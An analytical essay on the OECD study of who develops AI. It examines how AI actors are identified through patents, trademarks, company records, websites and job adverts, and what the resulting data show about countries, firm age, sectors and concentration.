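# The OECD study "Who develops AI-related innovations, goods and services?"

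## How the study finds AI developers in patents, trademarks and company records

*Who develops AI-related innovations, goods and services?* is a study of the companies, universities and other bodies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Hélène Dernis, Laurent Moussiegt, Daisuke Nawa and Mariagrazia Squicciarini wrote the 40-page paper. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that gathers statistics and advises its mostly wealthy member countries, published it on 22 September 2021 as number 121 in its Science, Technology and Industry Policy Papers series. The OECD defines AI as machine-based systems that influence their surroundings by making predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

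There is no official register of AI developers, and business statistics sort firms by industry, so a firm that builds AI may be listed under software, telecoms, cars or even farming. Dernis and colleagues therefore searched for AI developers in patents, trademarks and company records. They call the organisations they found AI "actors" and include only those active on large international markets. They describe the analysis as exploratory. Their main finding is that AI activity is concentrated in a few countries, sectors and organisations, and comes mostly from start-ups or large incumbents. The reliability of that finding depends a good deal on how they selected the actors.

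The study builds on two earlier OECD papers. The first, from 2020, set out how to identify AI in scientific articles, open-source software and patents. The second, *Artificial intelligence companies, goods and services* (Nakazato and Squicciarini, 2021), did the same for trademarks and announced further work on the companies behind them. It is part of an OECD programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills, which the German labour ministry supports. At the programme's conference in February 2021, Squicciarini (2021) previewed the new study's results, with data for 2014–18, in *The 5 W's of Artificial Intelligence*.

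A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. In exchange, the applicant has to describe the invention in a public document, which also gives the applicant's name, the filing date and a set of technical codes. A patent is therefore evidence that someone invented something technical and thought it worth paying to protect, but not that anyone sells it. The absence of a patent shows very little, because a firm may prefer secrecy or may not bother to apply. In *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS counted only 27 US applications in 2025 from OpenAI and 7 from Anthropic, both leading AI developers. It found no patents anywhere on the technology of DeepSeek, a prominent Chinese developer.

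A trademark is a sign, usually a name or logo, by which buyers recognise a product. The applicant has to describe the goods and services the sign will cover and assign them to classes in the Nice Classification, an international scheme with 34 classes for goods and 11 for services. A trademark is evidence that a good or service is on offer, or soon will be, and trademarks also cover services and non-technical innovations that nobody tries to patent. They are poor evidence of who built the AI, because a retailer that buys a chatbot can mention it in a trademark description just as the chatbot's maker can. Registers also contain unused marks, although Nakazato and Squicciarini point out that a 2017 rule lets the US office demand proof of use for each good or service listed.

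Patents and trademarks don't give the owner's age, size, industry or parent company. Researchers need company records for those details, and economists often take them from Orbis, a commercial database that Bureau van Dijk built from company registers and accounts. Without company records, the study could have ranked the names on patents and trademarks, but it could not have distinguished start-ups from established firms.

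### Tagging the patents

The method for patents comes from Baruffaldi, van Beuzekom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence*, a joint project of the OECD and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Germany. Dernis and Squicciarini were both on the team. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary of the project, *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the team first extracted keywords from scientific publications that the Scopus database already classes as AI, then extended and refined the list through text mining and expert review. As a safeguard, the experts also decided that a document must contain at least two of the keywords to count as AI-related based on its text.

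For patents, the team combined the keywords with classification codes. Examiners assign every application codes from the International Patent Classification or the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification. A code records the examiner's judgement of what the invention is, so it doesn't depend on the applicant's wording. But a suitable code may not exist yet, and many AI inventions are classified by their use. A neural network that reads X-rays, for example, may be filed under medical imaging. Keywords catch such inventions, but they also catch ones whose description mentions a neural network only in passing. When a keyword alone would be weak evidence, a code can support it. Specialists from eight patent offices, including the European, British and US ones, helped to refine the approach.

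An inventor who wants protection in several countries has to seek it in each of them, so one invention can lead to several patents, which statisticians group into a family. The OECD counts IP5 patent families, which are groups of filings that protect one invention in more than one patent office, including at least one of the five largest (those of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and China). An invention filed in the United States, Japan and Europe counts once, under its earliest filing date, while one filed only in China isn't counted. By this measure, Baruffaldi and colleagues estimate that AI made up a little over 2.3% of all inventions in 2017.

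The IP5 filter removes many purely domestic filings, whose numbers vary with national rules and subsidies, and it suits a study of international markets. But it also biases the sample towards large companies. De Rassenfosse et al. (2013), which Dernis co-wrote, made this criticism of indicators that count only applications with an international outlook. Such indicators favour high-value inventions, which often belong to large firms with substantial patenting budgets, and miss local inventions that can matter to small companies. Some of the concentration that the 2021 study reports may therefore come from the filter, but it is hard to tell how much without a parallel count of domestic filings.

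Many patents and some trademarks have several owners. To avoid counting these more than once, Squicciarini used fractional counting, which divides each item equally among its owners. If a patent family has two owners in Japan and one in the United States, Japan is credited with two thirds of the family and the United States with one third. In general, where family $i$ has $n_i$ owners, of whom $n_{ic}$ are in country $c$, the country's total is $\sum_i n_{ic}/n_i$. For the charts of patents and trademarks per owner, Squicciarini included only economies with at least 40 owners of AI patents and 10 owners of AI trademarks, which leaves out small countries.

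The OECD has since changed how it tags patents. Dernis and three new co-authors describe a "semi-automated" procedure in *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025). It still combines Cooperative Patent Classification codes with keywords, but the OECD can now update both as the field changes. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2025), the researchers find new terms by analysing the text of recent scientific papers. They then look for classification groups whose patents have AI terms in their titles or abstracts, and experts review the candidate groups. Dernis and colleagues thank patent examiners from Australia and France for helping with this review.

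The revision is meant to capture generative AI, which produces text or images and took off after the 2020 vocabulary was complete. The vocabulary's age matters little for filings from 2014–18, but using it to search recent patents would miss inventions described only in newer terms. The 2025 paper also changes the unit of analysis to applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets one international application later lead to patents in many countries. These applications give more timely figures than IP5 families, which can be identified only after a filing at a second office. The OECD's newer AI patent counts therefore differ from those of the 2021 study in both how AI patents are identified and what is counted.

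Poor tagging can seriously distort a patent dataset. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on hand-labelled patents. Of the patents it tagged as AI, 97.0% really concerned AI (its precision), and it found 91.3% of the real AI patents (its recall). A brief on the same work, Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, reports that the US patent office's own AI dataset finds fewer than 40% of true AI patents, and that nearly 60% of those it flags are mistakes. These errors are in the US dataset, not the OECD's method, but researchers had been using that official dataset as a reference.

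### Tagging the trademarks

The Nice classes used for trademarks are far too broad to identify AI. One class covers scientific instruments and nearly all computer hardware and software. Nakazato and Squicciarini had to rely on keywords alone, so they tested how much the choice of keywords changed the results.

Nakazato and Squicciarini pooled the AI vocabularies of four reports, one each from the OECD, the UK Intellectual Property Office, the Japan Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization. Only 15 keywords appear in all four reports, among them "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network". Another 90 appear in two or three, and 297 in just one. They then searched trademark descriptions from the EU, Japanese and US offices for 2009–18, with incomplete data for 2018, using seven different search rules.

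| The description contains at least | EU | Japan | US | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One keyword from any report | 31,063 | 25,050 | 45,359 | 101,472 |
| Two keywords from any report | 6,385 | 2,942 | 9,254 | 18,581 |
| Three keywords from any report | 2,436 | 805 | 3,162 | 6,403 |
| One keyword that two or more reports share | 6,038 | 1,994 | 10,317 | 18,349 |
| Two keywords that two or more reports share (the authors' choice) | 803 | 279 | 2,342 | 3,424 |
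| One keyword that all four reports share | 2,997 | 1,814 | 6,110 | 10,921 |
| Two keywords that all four reports share | 460 | 155 | 1,373 | 1,988 |

The loosest rule yields 51 times as many AI trademarks as the strictest, from the same data. Requiring more keywords, or keywords that more of the reports recognise, reduces false positives (trademarks tagged as AI that have little to do with AI) but increases false negatives (AI trademarks that the search misses).

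Three invented product descriptions show the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. A hotel-booking app whose description includes "chatbot" and no other keyword would pass if one keyword were enough, but it fails the study's rule. If the chatbot does run on AI, that is a false negative. A market-research package that offers "data mining" and "logistic regression" passes the study's rule, because at least two of the reports list each term. Many people would call this a false positive, since logistic regression is a standard statistical technique. The strictest rule would exclude the package, because neither term is on all four lists. But it would also exclude a product that advertises "artificial intelligence" and a "chatbot", because "chatbot" isn't on all four lists either.

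The chosen rule is strict. In the table, 10,921 trademarks have at least one keyword that all four reports accept, but only 3,424 pass the rule. The rule must therefore drop at least 7,497 trademarks whose descriptions contain a term as central as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Some of them should be dropped, because "artificial intelligence" is easy to add to a list of services, but probably not all of them. A two-keyword rule is especially likely to miss a small firm with one product and a short, plain description.

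Nakazato and Squicciarini based their choice of rule partly on the OECD's earlier experience with patents and partly on their reading of a random sample of the trademarks each rule had picked out. They report that the rule they chose gave robust results. They don't publish the share of the sample that was right or wrong, so the seven counts come without error rates.

The rule itself also has weaknesses. It treats a keyword as sound if two reports agree on it, but the OECD and UK lists are largely the same, so many keywords qualify on what may be a single opinion. The list also has overlapping entries, such as "support vector machine" and "vector machine". The authors don't discuss whether the search guards against this. If it doesn't, a single phrase could meet a two-keyword test. And long descriptions are more likely than short ones to contain two keywords, which may partly explain the finding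 that AI trademarks cover more classes of goods and services than trademarks in general.

The choice of rule for identifying AI trademarks also changes their geographic distribution, which matters more for a study of who develops AI and where. Under the loosest rule, the US office accounts for 45% of AI trademarks and the Japanese office for 25%. Under the chosen rule, the shares are 68% and 8%. Differences in drafting habits, or the difficulty of matching Japanese text to a largely English vocabulary, could explain some of the shift. An office's share is not the same as a country's share of owners, since foreign firms also file in the United States. But firms tend to file at home first, so the high American share of AI trademarks deserves some caution.

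Trademarks have no equivalent of the patent family either. The totals in the table are plain sums over three offices, so "AlphaGo", the name DeepMind registered at all three for its Go-playing program, counts three times. An owner that files at all three offices therefore has a higher total than one that sells the same range only at home. Squicciarini's slides cover only the narrower period of 2014–18, but this leaves out few trademarks, since about 95% of the 3,424 date from those five years.

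### Linking owners to companies

Each name on the two lists must then be matched to a company. According to the OECD's abstract and the slides, the study linked the patents and trademarks to company-level data, but neither source gives the matching procedure, match rate or sample size. The steps and figures below come from other work on the same task, so they show how large the problem usually is, not how well the study handled it.

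Patent and trademark offices record owners' names as text, so a simple count would list "Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd.", the same name without the comma, and a misspelling as three owners. To avoid this, researchers usually clean the names first by putting them in capitals, removing punctuation and standardising legal endings such as Ltd or GmbH. They then link any name that exactly matches one in the company database. For the rest, a program scores how similar each name is to possible matches, and the researchers accept pairs above a chosen threshold and check doubtful ones by hand. Lowering the threshold finds more real matches but also links more unrelated firms with similar names.

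Lotti and Marin (2013), in *Matching of PATSTAT applications to AIDA firms*, used roughly this method for Italy. They started with 272,475 firms and linked them to 49,369 applications at the European Patent Office. That covered 68% of the applications by Italian firms in 1977–2009, and 89% of those in 2000–2009. The share is probably higher for recent years because company databases have poor coverage of firms that closed or merged long ago. Even so, about one recent application in nine was not matched to a firm, although the work covered only one country with one main language and used a purpose-built cleaning routine. The OECD team also had to handle Chinese, Japanese and Korean names written in Latin letters.

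Squicciarini and Dernis, who helped write the 2021 study, had already linked patent owners to a commercial company database for 15 countries in *A Cross-Country Characterisation of the Patenting Behaviour of Firms* (2013). They used official business statistics to discuss how representative the database was, and restricted the work to firms with 20 or more employees. That cut-off would seriously weaken a study of AI developers because it would remove a large share of the start-ups.

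Subsidiaries pose a different problem, which cleaning up names does not solve. Nakazato and Squicciarini tidied the names of their leading trademark owners by hand, but DeepMind still appears separately from Google, which had bought it. Both entries are correct because the two are distinct legal owners. However, a researcher who uses DeepMind's own company record would classify it as a start-up, since it was a fairly small London firm founded in 2010, while one who uses its parent group's record would classify it as part of an incumbent, one of the largest companies in the world. Counting legal owners separately therefore makes the field look younger and less concentrated than counting corporate groups does.

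Industry codes have a similar problem. Large groups often hold their intellectual property in a special-purpose company, and "Nant Holdings IP, LLC", another of the leading trademark owners, appears from its name to be one. The code on such a company's record may refer to holding assets rather than to what the group makes. Universities and public research bodies, which Squicciarini's slides include among the possible developers of AI, may have no company record at all.

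Some firms have missing or partial records. A company that registered last year may not have filed accounts yet, and most private companies in the United States don't have to publish any. Founders sometimes apply for a patent in their own names before the company exists. The unmatched owners are therefore likely to be younger and smaller than the rest, and dropping them makes AI developers as a group look older and larger than they are. Firms can also look larger than they were when they filed if the database holds only their latest headcount. A company that filed its first AI patent in 2014 with a dozen staff may then enter the analysis with the several hundred it employed by 2020.

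## What patents and trademarks show about who develops AI

In *Who develops AI-related innovations, goods and services?*, Dernis and her co-authors found that the start-ups and large incumbents behind most AI development are in the United States, Japan, Korea and China, and to a lesser extent in Europe. Most of them work in sectors related to information and communication technology (ICT), and they often combine AI with technologies, goods or services specific to another sector. The abstract gives no figures for these findings, but related datasets do, and they support some of the findings much better than others.

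The most useful dataset comes from Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025), in *Owning the Intelligence*. They started from the AI patents granted worldwide in 2010–23, which Stanford University's AI Index team had identified with keywords and classification codes. They then looked up the owners in Orbis, along with any parent company that held more than half of an owner. This gave them about 50,700 owners and 414,249 patents. The design is close to the OECD's, but it leaves out trademarks and includes inventions protected in only one country, which the OECD's IP5 rule excludes. Orbis had no information on the applicant for about 17% of the AI patents.

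### Countries

Patent counts by Santarlasci and colleagues support the OECD study's finding about countries. They count 220,463 AI patents for owners in China, 80,371 for the United States, 38,054 for South Korea and 36,436 for Japan. These are the same four countries that the OECD team named, and together they account for about nine in ten of the total. The whole European Union has 16,689, or 4%. It has more AI-patenting organisations than Japan (2,693 against 2,092), but they hold about six patents each on average, compared with about 17 in Japan.

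The order of the four countries is much less certain. China's lead depends partly on counting patents that protect an invention only in China. *World Corporate Top R&D Investors* (Dernis, Gkotsis and colleagues, 2019) looked instead at the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research and development. According to a summary by ITIF (2019), a US think tank on technology policy, 43% of the inventors on these companies' international AI patents in 2014–16 were in Japan, 20% in the United States, and 10% each in the EU, China and Korea. For AI-related scientific articles in the same years, 44% of authors were in the United States and only 8% in Japan. Santarlasci and colleagues found that later patents cite American AI patents the most, which is a rough sign of influence.

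The United States probably had a larger share of AI-related trademarks than of AI-related patents. In Squicciarini's preview charts for 2014–18, the scale for the five leading economies ends at 30% for patents and 60% for trademarks. Charts usually end just above their tallest bar, so one economy, presumably the United States, probably owned more than half of the trademarks. The scale for all other economies ends at 4% in both charts.

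Some of that American lead comes from the choice of offices, which includes American firms' domestic filings but not those of Chinese or Korean firms. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, still ranks second among all owners, but only because it filed 46 trademarks in the EU.

### Age and size

The description of AI developers as "start-ups or large incumbents" implies that relatively few fall in between. The leading trademark owners fit this description reasonably well. Nakazato and Squicciarini list IBM and Intel alongside Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, and Uptake, an American industrial-software company, both founded in 2014. But most start-ups have only one or two product names to register, so they are unlikely to appear in a list of the biggest filers.

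Santarlasci and colleagues report that the ages of organisations that patent AI centre on 15 to 20 years. The average age is just above 15 in China, South Korea and Israel, 31 in the United States and in Europe as a whole, 40 in Germany and 48 in Japan. They take this as a sign that many young firms, probably start-ups, are patenting AI alongside old corporations.

An average age can't really show that a country has a mix of young and old firms, though. A country where half the firms are two years old and half are 60 has an average of 31, and so does a country where every firm is 31. Santarlasci and colleagues also found that ages vary more in the countries with older firms, which fits such a mix. But a typical age of 15 to 20 is rather old for a start-up.

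The evidence for large incumbents is better. Multinational companies make up 23% of the owners in the 2025 data but hold 56% of the patents, about 20 each, while purely national organisations hold fewer than five each. (A multinational need not be old or especially large, but most of the ones with many patents are both.)

Igna and Venturini, in *The determinants of AI innovation across European firms*, offer a reason why both established and younger firms might do well. They studied 20,192 companies that applied for digital-technology patents at the European Patent Office between 1995 and 2016, of which only 625 had AI patents. The companies that had patented most in ICT were the most likely to move into AI, and those that already had more AI patents later produced more of them. Both findings favour incumbents. But companies with narrow or mature expertise were less productive in AI, and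 Igna and Venturini conclude that mature innovators lost ground to relatively younger ones.

All work on age and size depends on the Orbis company records, some of which are wrong. Among the 20 largest patent owners in the 2025 paper, Orbis lists State Grid Corporation of China, one of the largest employers in the world, as a "small company" with no sector. It gives 2001 as the founding year of Zhejiang University, which traces its history to 1897. Such mistakes are easy to spot in a table of 20 famous names but much harder to spot among tens of thousands of obscure ones.

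### Sectors and products

The OECD team found that a majority of AI actors operate in ICT-related sectors. In the later patent data they don't.

| Sector of the owner | Share of owners | Share of AI patents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information and communication | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| Manufacturing | 25.4% | 22.9% |
| Professional, scientific and technical activities | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Education | 2.9% | 18.3% |
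| All other sectors | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| Unknown | 10.3% | 9.0% |

Part of the gap arises because "ICT-related" normally includes companies that make computers and electronics, which this table lists under manufacturing. Santarlasci and colleagues report that makers of electronics, electrical equipment and machinery account for 63% of the manufacturers with AI patents. Adding all of them to information and communication, which overcounts ICT-related companies, still gives only about 40% of all owners, or 45% of those with a known sector.

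The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of patents and from the trademarks. Six of the 20 largest owners in the 2025 data are Chinese universities. Universities have little reason to seek protection abroad for most of their inventions, so an IP5 filter would remove many of these patents. Universities are also the most obvious exception to the description of AI developers as start-ups or large incumbents. The period also matters, because manufacturers received more AI patents than any other sector until 2019, when information and communication overtook them. Education passed manufacturing in 2021.

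An industry code also doesn't show what an invention is for. Santarlasci and colleagues say they can't tell whether a manufacturer patents AI to use in its own factories or to sell, or how much of a software company's AI ends up in manufacturing.

The OECD team's finding about mixed portfolios is useful here because it concerns the inventions and products themselves. An organisation that protects both AI and braking systems, for example, is probably applying AI to cars. The 2025 patents show the same link between AI and cars. Vehicle makers are only 5.2% of the manufacturers with AI patents but hold 16% of the manufacturers' patents, which Santarlasci and colleagues attribute to autonomous driving.

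Nakazato and Squicciarini looked at which other words appear in the descriptions of AI-related trademarks. In the class that covers computers and instruments, words for video, audio and data analysis were common. In business services, the common words were analytics, consultancy and online marketing. Plenty, an American indoor-farming company whose marks include "Loving produce from seed to smile", shares 13th place among owners of AI-related trademarks.

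Education services were another large group, with "training" and "education" the most frequent words. These trademarks are a doubtful sign of AI development, because a company that runs courses on machine learning may well mention both "machine learning" and "neural network" in its trademark description without building any AI.

### How few owners hold how much

Nakazato and Squicciarini list the top 20 holders of AI-related trademarks, with 21 names because of a tie. Together, these 21 hold about 597 of the 3,424 AI-related trademarks from 2009–18, or 17%. NVIDIA, the American chip company, has the most, with 87, followed by Huawei with 51, the Chinese search company Baidu with 42, IBM with 40 and DeepMind with 35. Twelve of the 21 are in the United States, six in Asia, two in the United Kingdom and one in Canada.

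According to Igna and Venturini, the 2019 report on top R&D investors attributes around 75% of the world's AI patents to those 2,000 companies. That is more than four times the trademark share, but the two shares are not directly comparable. The trademark share covers only 21 owners, selected because they hold the most AI trademarks, while the 2,000 companies were selected for their total R&D spending. The two shares also cover different periods.

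The 75% figure suggests that most AI patents belong to companies with large research budgets, which supports what the OECD study found about incumbents. But it is weak evidence that AI is unusually concentrated, because the same 2,000 companies carry out most of the world's business R&D and probably hold a large share of patents in almost any technology.

The patent totals in the 2025 paper allow a fairer comparison, between roughly equal numbers of owners.

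| | AI-related trademarks, 2009–18 | AI patents granted, 2010–23 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All owners | 3,424 | 414,249 |
| Largest owner | NVIDIA, 87 (2.5%) | IBM, 9,138 (2.2%) |
| Five largest | 255 (7.4%) | 25,158 (6.1%) |
| Largest 20 (21 for trademarks) | 597 (17.4%) | 57,406 (13.9%) |

On this measure, patents and trademarks are about equally concentrated, and neither is dominated by a handful of owners. Patent ownership is certainly unequal, since 20 of 50,700 organisations hold a seventh of all AI patents. But the study's phrase "strongly concentrated" describes countries, four of which hold nine tenths of the patents, much better than it describes individual owners.

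Counting corporate groups instead of legal owners would raise the top owners' shares. Google has 20 trademarks and DeepMind has 35, so together they would rank second. Two Baidu companies are among the 20 largest patent owners, and together they would rank second to IBM. The total also includes many Chinese patents with no foreign counterpart, so the top owners' share of IP5 families could well be higher.

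Santarlasci and colleagues also measured concentration within each sector, as the share of the sector's AI patents held by its five largest owners. If owner $i$ has $P_{is}$ patents in sector $s$, this is

$$CR5_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top 5}} P_{is}}{\sum_i P_{is}}.$$

In the median sector, the five largest owners hold between 25% and 30% of the patents. In a few sectors they hold more than 80%, and Santarlasci and colleagues suggest that these are industries such as semiconductors or defence, where entry is difficult. A sector's share can also be high because it has very few owners. Households as employers, for example, has three owners and four patents in the data, so its top five automatically hold 100%.

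The trademark ranking also mostly reflects filings from 2017 and 2018, which account for three quarters of the 3,424 marks. Owners filed 12 marks in 2009, 879 in 2017 and 1,688 in 2018, and the 2018 figure is incomplete. A company needed only 15 marks to make the list, so a single product launch with many filings could put it there. Five of the 21 owners filed at only one office, including FiNC, a Japanese health-app company that filed all 27 of its marks in Japan. This is hard to reconcile with the study's focus on large international markets, unless one large national market is enough.

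The leading owners of AI patents and AI trademarks also differ. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found that the largest AI patent portfolios at the end of 2016 belonged to IBM, Microsoft, Toshiba, Samsung and NEC. Of these, only IBM and NEC are among the 21 leading owners of AI trademarks. NVIDIA, which tops the trademark list, isn't among the 20 largest patent owners for 2010–23. A study that used only one of the two would miss many of the main organisations in the other, which is a good reason to combine them, as the OECD study does.

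More recent filings show no sign of concentration in a few companies. IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026) counts 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide for 2025. Samsung filed the most, with 2,162, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. Together, these three companies filed 2.7% of the total. Samsung also led in the United States with 682 applications, followed by Google with 671 and Microsoft with 585.

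### The laboratories that rarely patent

These rankings miss some important AI developers. Even worldwide, IFI Claims attributes only 35 of the 2025 applications to OpenAI and 8 to Anthropic, and it could find no patents from DeepSeek or Elon Musk's company xAI. Samsung has about 50 times as many applications as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so these counts are clearly a poor measure of a company's importance in AI development.

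In Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), IFI's Lily Iacurci explains that some companies keep a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively, and Musk has called patents a thing "for the weak". Patent counts also lag behind fast-growing companies because patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. About two years before its latest count, IFI had found fewer than five OpenAI patents.

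Counting publications would produce yet another ranking. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns users of its company tracker that patents and papers can lead to different conclusions about a company's AI output, because some companies put more effort into one than the other.

This objection is weaker against the 2021 study than it would be against a study using the same method today. The preview data cover 2014–18, when Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI did not exist and OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with little to sell. Google and DeepMind did much of the leading research in those years, and both are on the trademark list.

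The OECD team could also reply that they were looking for organisations anywhere in the economy that deploy AI technologies or bring AI goods and services to market, not for the builders of the best models. A lift manufacturer that patents a neural network for scheduling its lifts fits that description as much as a laboratory does. The team added trademarks to patents partly to find companies that sell AI without patenting it. Squicciarini told the 2021 conference that none of the approaches gives the full picture.

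The first half of this reply is convincing. A study of AI across the economy shouldn't be judged as a ranking of laboratories unless someone reads it as one.

The second half, about trademarks, only partly works. Even a company that keeps its training methods secret has to make its product names public, so a laboratory like Anthropic can appear in the data with a single qualifying trademark. However, the trademark's description has to contain two of the 105 accepted keywords, and Nakazato and Squicciarini's list includes "chatbot" but not "language model", a gap that an up-to-date list would fix.

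DeepMind's fifth place is weaker support for using trademarks than it seems. DeepMind also files patents, so trademarks aren't the only way to find it. Its rank also depends heavily on the seven names, including AlphaGo, that count three times each and make up at least 21 of its 35 marks. If every name registered at all three offices counted once, DeepMind would fall to about twelfth.

The number of trademarks a company owns also does not necessarily reflect how much AI it develops. Vodafone, a mobile-phone operator, has 29 AI-related marks and Google has 20. A laboratory that sells one very successful model under one name would have far fewer than either. Trademarks can therefore help identify such a laboratory as an AI actor, but they can't correct its weight in measures of concentration, where it would still count as the owner of one or two marks among thousands.

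## What websites, job adverts and market data add

OECD researchers also searched websites and job adverts for AI developers who might not appear in patent or trademark data, since a laboratory that files no patents still needs a website and staff. In 2026 the OECD added a database of start-ups and an analysis of the market for AI models, with evidence on funding, prices and competition.

### Websites

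GlassAI, a company whose software reads the text of public websites in bulk, collected experimental data for the OECD on companies in the UK and the United States. The search used the AI keywords from the OECD's 2020 patent work. Squicciarini presented the first results in February 2021.

| Age of company | UK (2,256 companies) | US (8,221 companies) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 5 years | 42% | 51% |
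| 5–9 years | 31% | 27% |
| 10 years or more | 27% | 22% |

The companies in GlassAI's data are far younger than the typical owner of an AI patent. In the patent data for 2010–23, American owners are 31 years old on average. For the American companies in GlassAI's data to have the same average age, the oldest 22% would need to average about 120 years.

IBM counts once on a list of websites, and so does a start-up with two employees. Since every country has many more small firms than large ones, almost any count of companies will make a field look as if it consists mostly of small, young firms. The website data are good evidence that many AI developers are start-ups, but they can't show whether large incumbents develop most of the AI, because they don't measure how much each company develops.

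The slides credit these results to a forthcoming paper by the same four researchers as the 2021 study, but the OECD published the website research separately. In *Identifying artificial intelligence actors using online data*, Dernis, Calvino and colleagues (2023) extended that research to Canada and Germany and included universities. They found that companies with AI keywords on their websites tend to be young and small and to work mainly in information and communication. Most have AI at the core of their business and aim to provide solutions for customers. The universities cluster in and around large cities, but those places don't necessarily have the most intense AI activity.

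The finding about core business partly results from the method. A company that sells AI has good reason to write about it on its website, while a car maker with a large AI department may write mostly about cars. A consultancy can also easily add "machine learning" to its home page, without having to satisfy an examiner as a patent applicant does. Websites are therefore better for finding possible AI developers than for confirming that they develop AI.

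### Job adverts and combined sources

A job advert is better evidence than website text in one respect, because the employer is offering to pay someone. The OECD paper *Demand for AI skills in jobs* (2021) counted AI-related vacancies in Canada, Singapore, the UK and the United States. As with trademarks, it compared the totals from requiring different numbers of keywords.

Job adverts can reveal a laboratory that keeps its technology secret, because it still has to recruit researchers. They miss founders who write their own software and people hired through personal contacts, and an agency's advert may not name the employer. Adverts also pick up many organisations that only want to use AI. According to the UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a more recent analysis of vacancies, almost 20,000 UK employers were potentially recruiting for AI, nearly nine times the number of UK companies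 in GlassAI's early data.

The skills in an advert give some clue to what the employer is doing. Samek, Squicciarini and Cammeraat mapped the skills that American employers requested together in AI-related adverts in 2017–19. Neural networks were at the centre of the map, and the other skills formed groups covering methods that advance AI, applications, robotics and supporting software. An employer that mostly wants skills in methods that advance AI is probably developing it, but the groups are connected, and many jobs need skills from several. When Squicciarini presented the map, one of the questions for discussion was whether "core" AI development can be separated from applications.

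Squicciarini also compared three sources (patents and trademarks, websites, and job adverts) for the UK and the United States in 2014–18. The comparison gives four shares, about 50%, 24%, 21% and 5%, which add up to 100%. If three of these are for organisations that appear in only one source, and the fourth is for those that appear in more than one, then no source covers more than about 74% of the total, whichever share is which. In that case, at least a quarter of the organisations don't appear in the patent and trademark data, although some of those may use AI without developing it.

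Calvino, Samek and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterising AI adopters*, merged all three sources with company accounts for the UK. They call every firm they found an "adopter", including firms that invent AI, and sort the adopters into three groups:

- AI innovators own AI-related patents or trademarks.
- Firms with an AI core business own neither but mention AI keywords on their websites.
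- Other AI employers appear only through their job adverts.

A software start-up with an AI trademark would count as an innovator, for example, but without the trademark it would count as a core-business firm. A supermarket whose only sign of AI activity is a job advert for a machine-learning engineer would count as an AI employer. The "core business" label can overstate AI's role in a firm, because the firm may have mentioned AI only in passing.

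*AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) shows, using the UK data for 2019, that innovators and core-business firms are concentrated in the ICT sector, while firms that only hire AI staff are spread more widely across industries. This supports the 2021 study's finding that most AI actors are in ICT-related sectors, at least for the UK. But that finding depends on the source, because a study based on job adverts would have found a smaller share in ICT.

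The UK adopters tend to be larger and more productive than other firms, and many are in or around London. This can be consistent with the small companies in the website study, because a firm with 40 staff is small by most standards but still much larger than the average British firm. The UK data also include firms found through job adverts, and large firms advertise more jobs. Calvino and colleagues found that the younger adopters hire AI workers more intensively, so a small firm may do a lot of AI work for its size.

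### Developing AI and using it

Developing AI means creating a new technique, model or product, while using it can mean just paying for a chatbot. This difference has become much more important since 2021 because use has spread so quickly. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35%. A method that can't separate users from developers would now count about a third of these firms as AI actors.

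Calvino, Costa and Haerle found in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* that large firms use AI the most across 15 OECD countries, and that differences between sectors don't explain this. In results Calvino presented, firms with 250 or more employees were more likely to use AI than the smallest firms in every country, by 5 percentage points in Korea and 37 in Belgium. These estimates adjust for the firm's sector and, where the data exist, its age. Age made no clear difference to AI use in most countries, whereas the companies that write about AI on their websites are mostly young.

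The OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes an American survey from before the boom in generative AI. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, older firms were less likely to use AI, but among larger firms they were more likely to use it. Use was therefore relatively common in young small firms and in old large ones. This closely resembles the 2021 study's "start-ups or large incumbents", even though the survey asked about use rather than development. The similarity supports the study's finding but is also a reason for caution, because the study's definition of AI actors includes organisations that "deploy" AI.

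Results from different surveys can also be difficult to compare. A 2022 survey for the UK government found that 15% of small firms, 34% of medium-sized ones and 68% of large ones had adopted AI. These rates are hard to reconcile with the ONS figure of around 12% for late 2023. The OECD suggests that differences in methods and samples limit such comparisons, and that comparisons within one survey, such as between large and small firms, are more useful.

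Some firms are both developers and users. The same OECD review reports that Bank of America, Boeing and General Electric are among the leading recipients of US AI patents because they develop tools for their own needs. A patent search correctly identifies them as developers, although none of them mainly sells AI.

The distinction also affects conclusions about productivity. Firms that use AI tend to be more productive, but Calvino reports that this advantage shrinks considerably after accounting for staff skills and other digital technology. This suggests that firms that were already strong are more likely to adopt AI. However, such selection doesn't seem to explain the advantage of French AI developers.

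### Start-ups and their funding

Patent and trademark data include a start-up only after it has filed an application. In *The OECD Start-ups Database*, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026), including Dernis, identified start-ups first and then added any patents and trademarks those firms held. The database covers nearly 4.5 million start-ups founded between 2000 and 2025, with details of their founders, funding rounds, finances and exits, such as a sale to another company.

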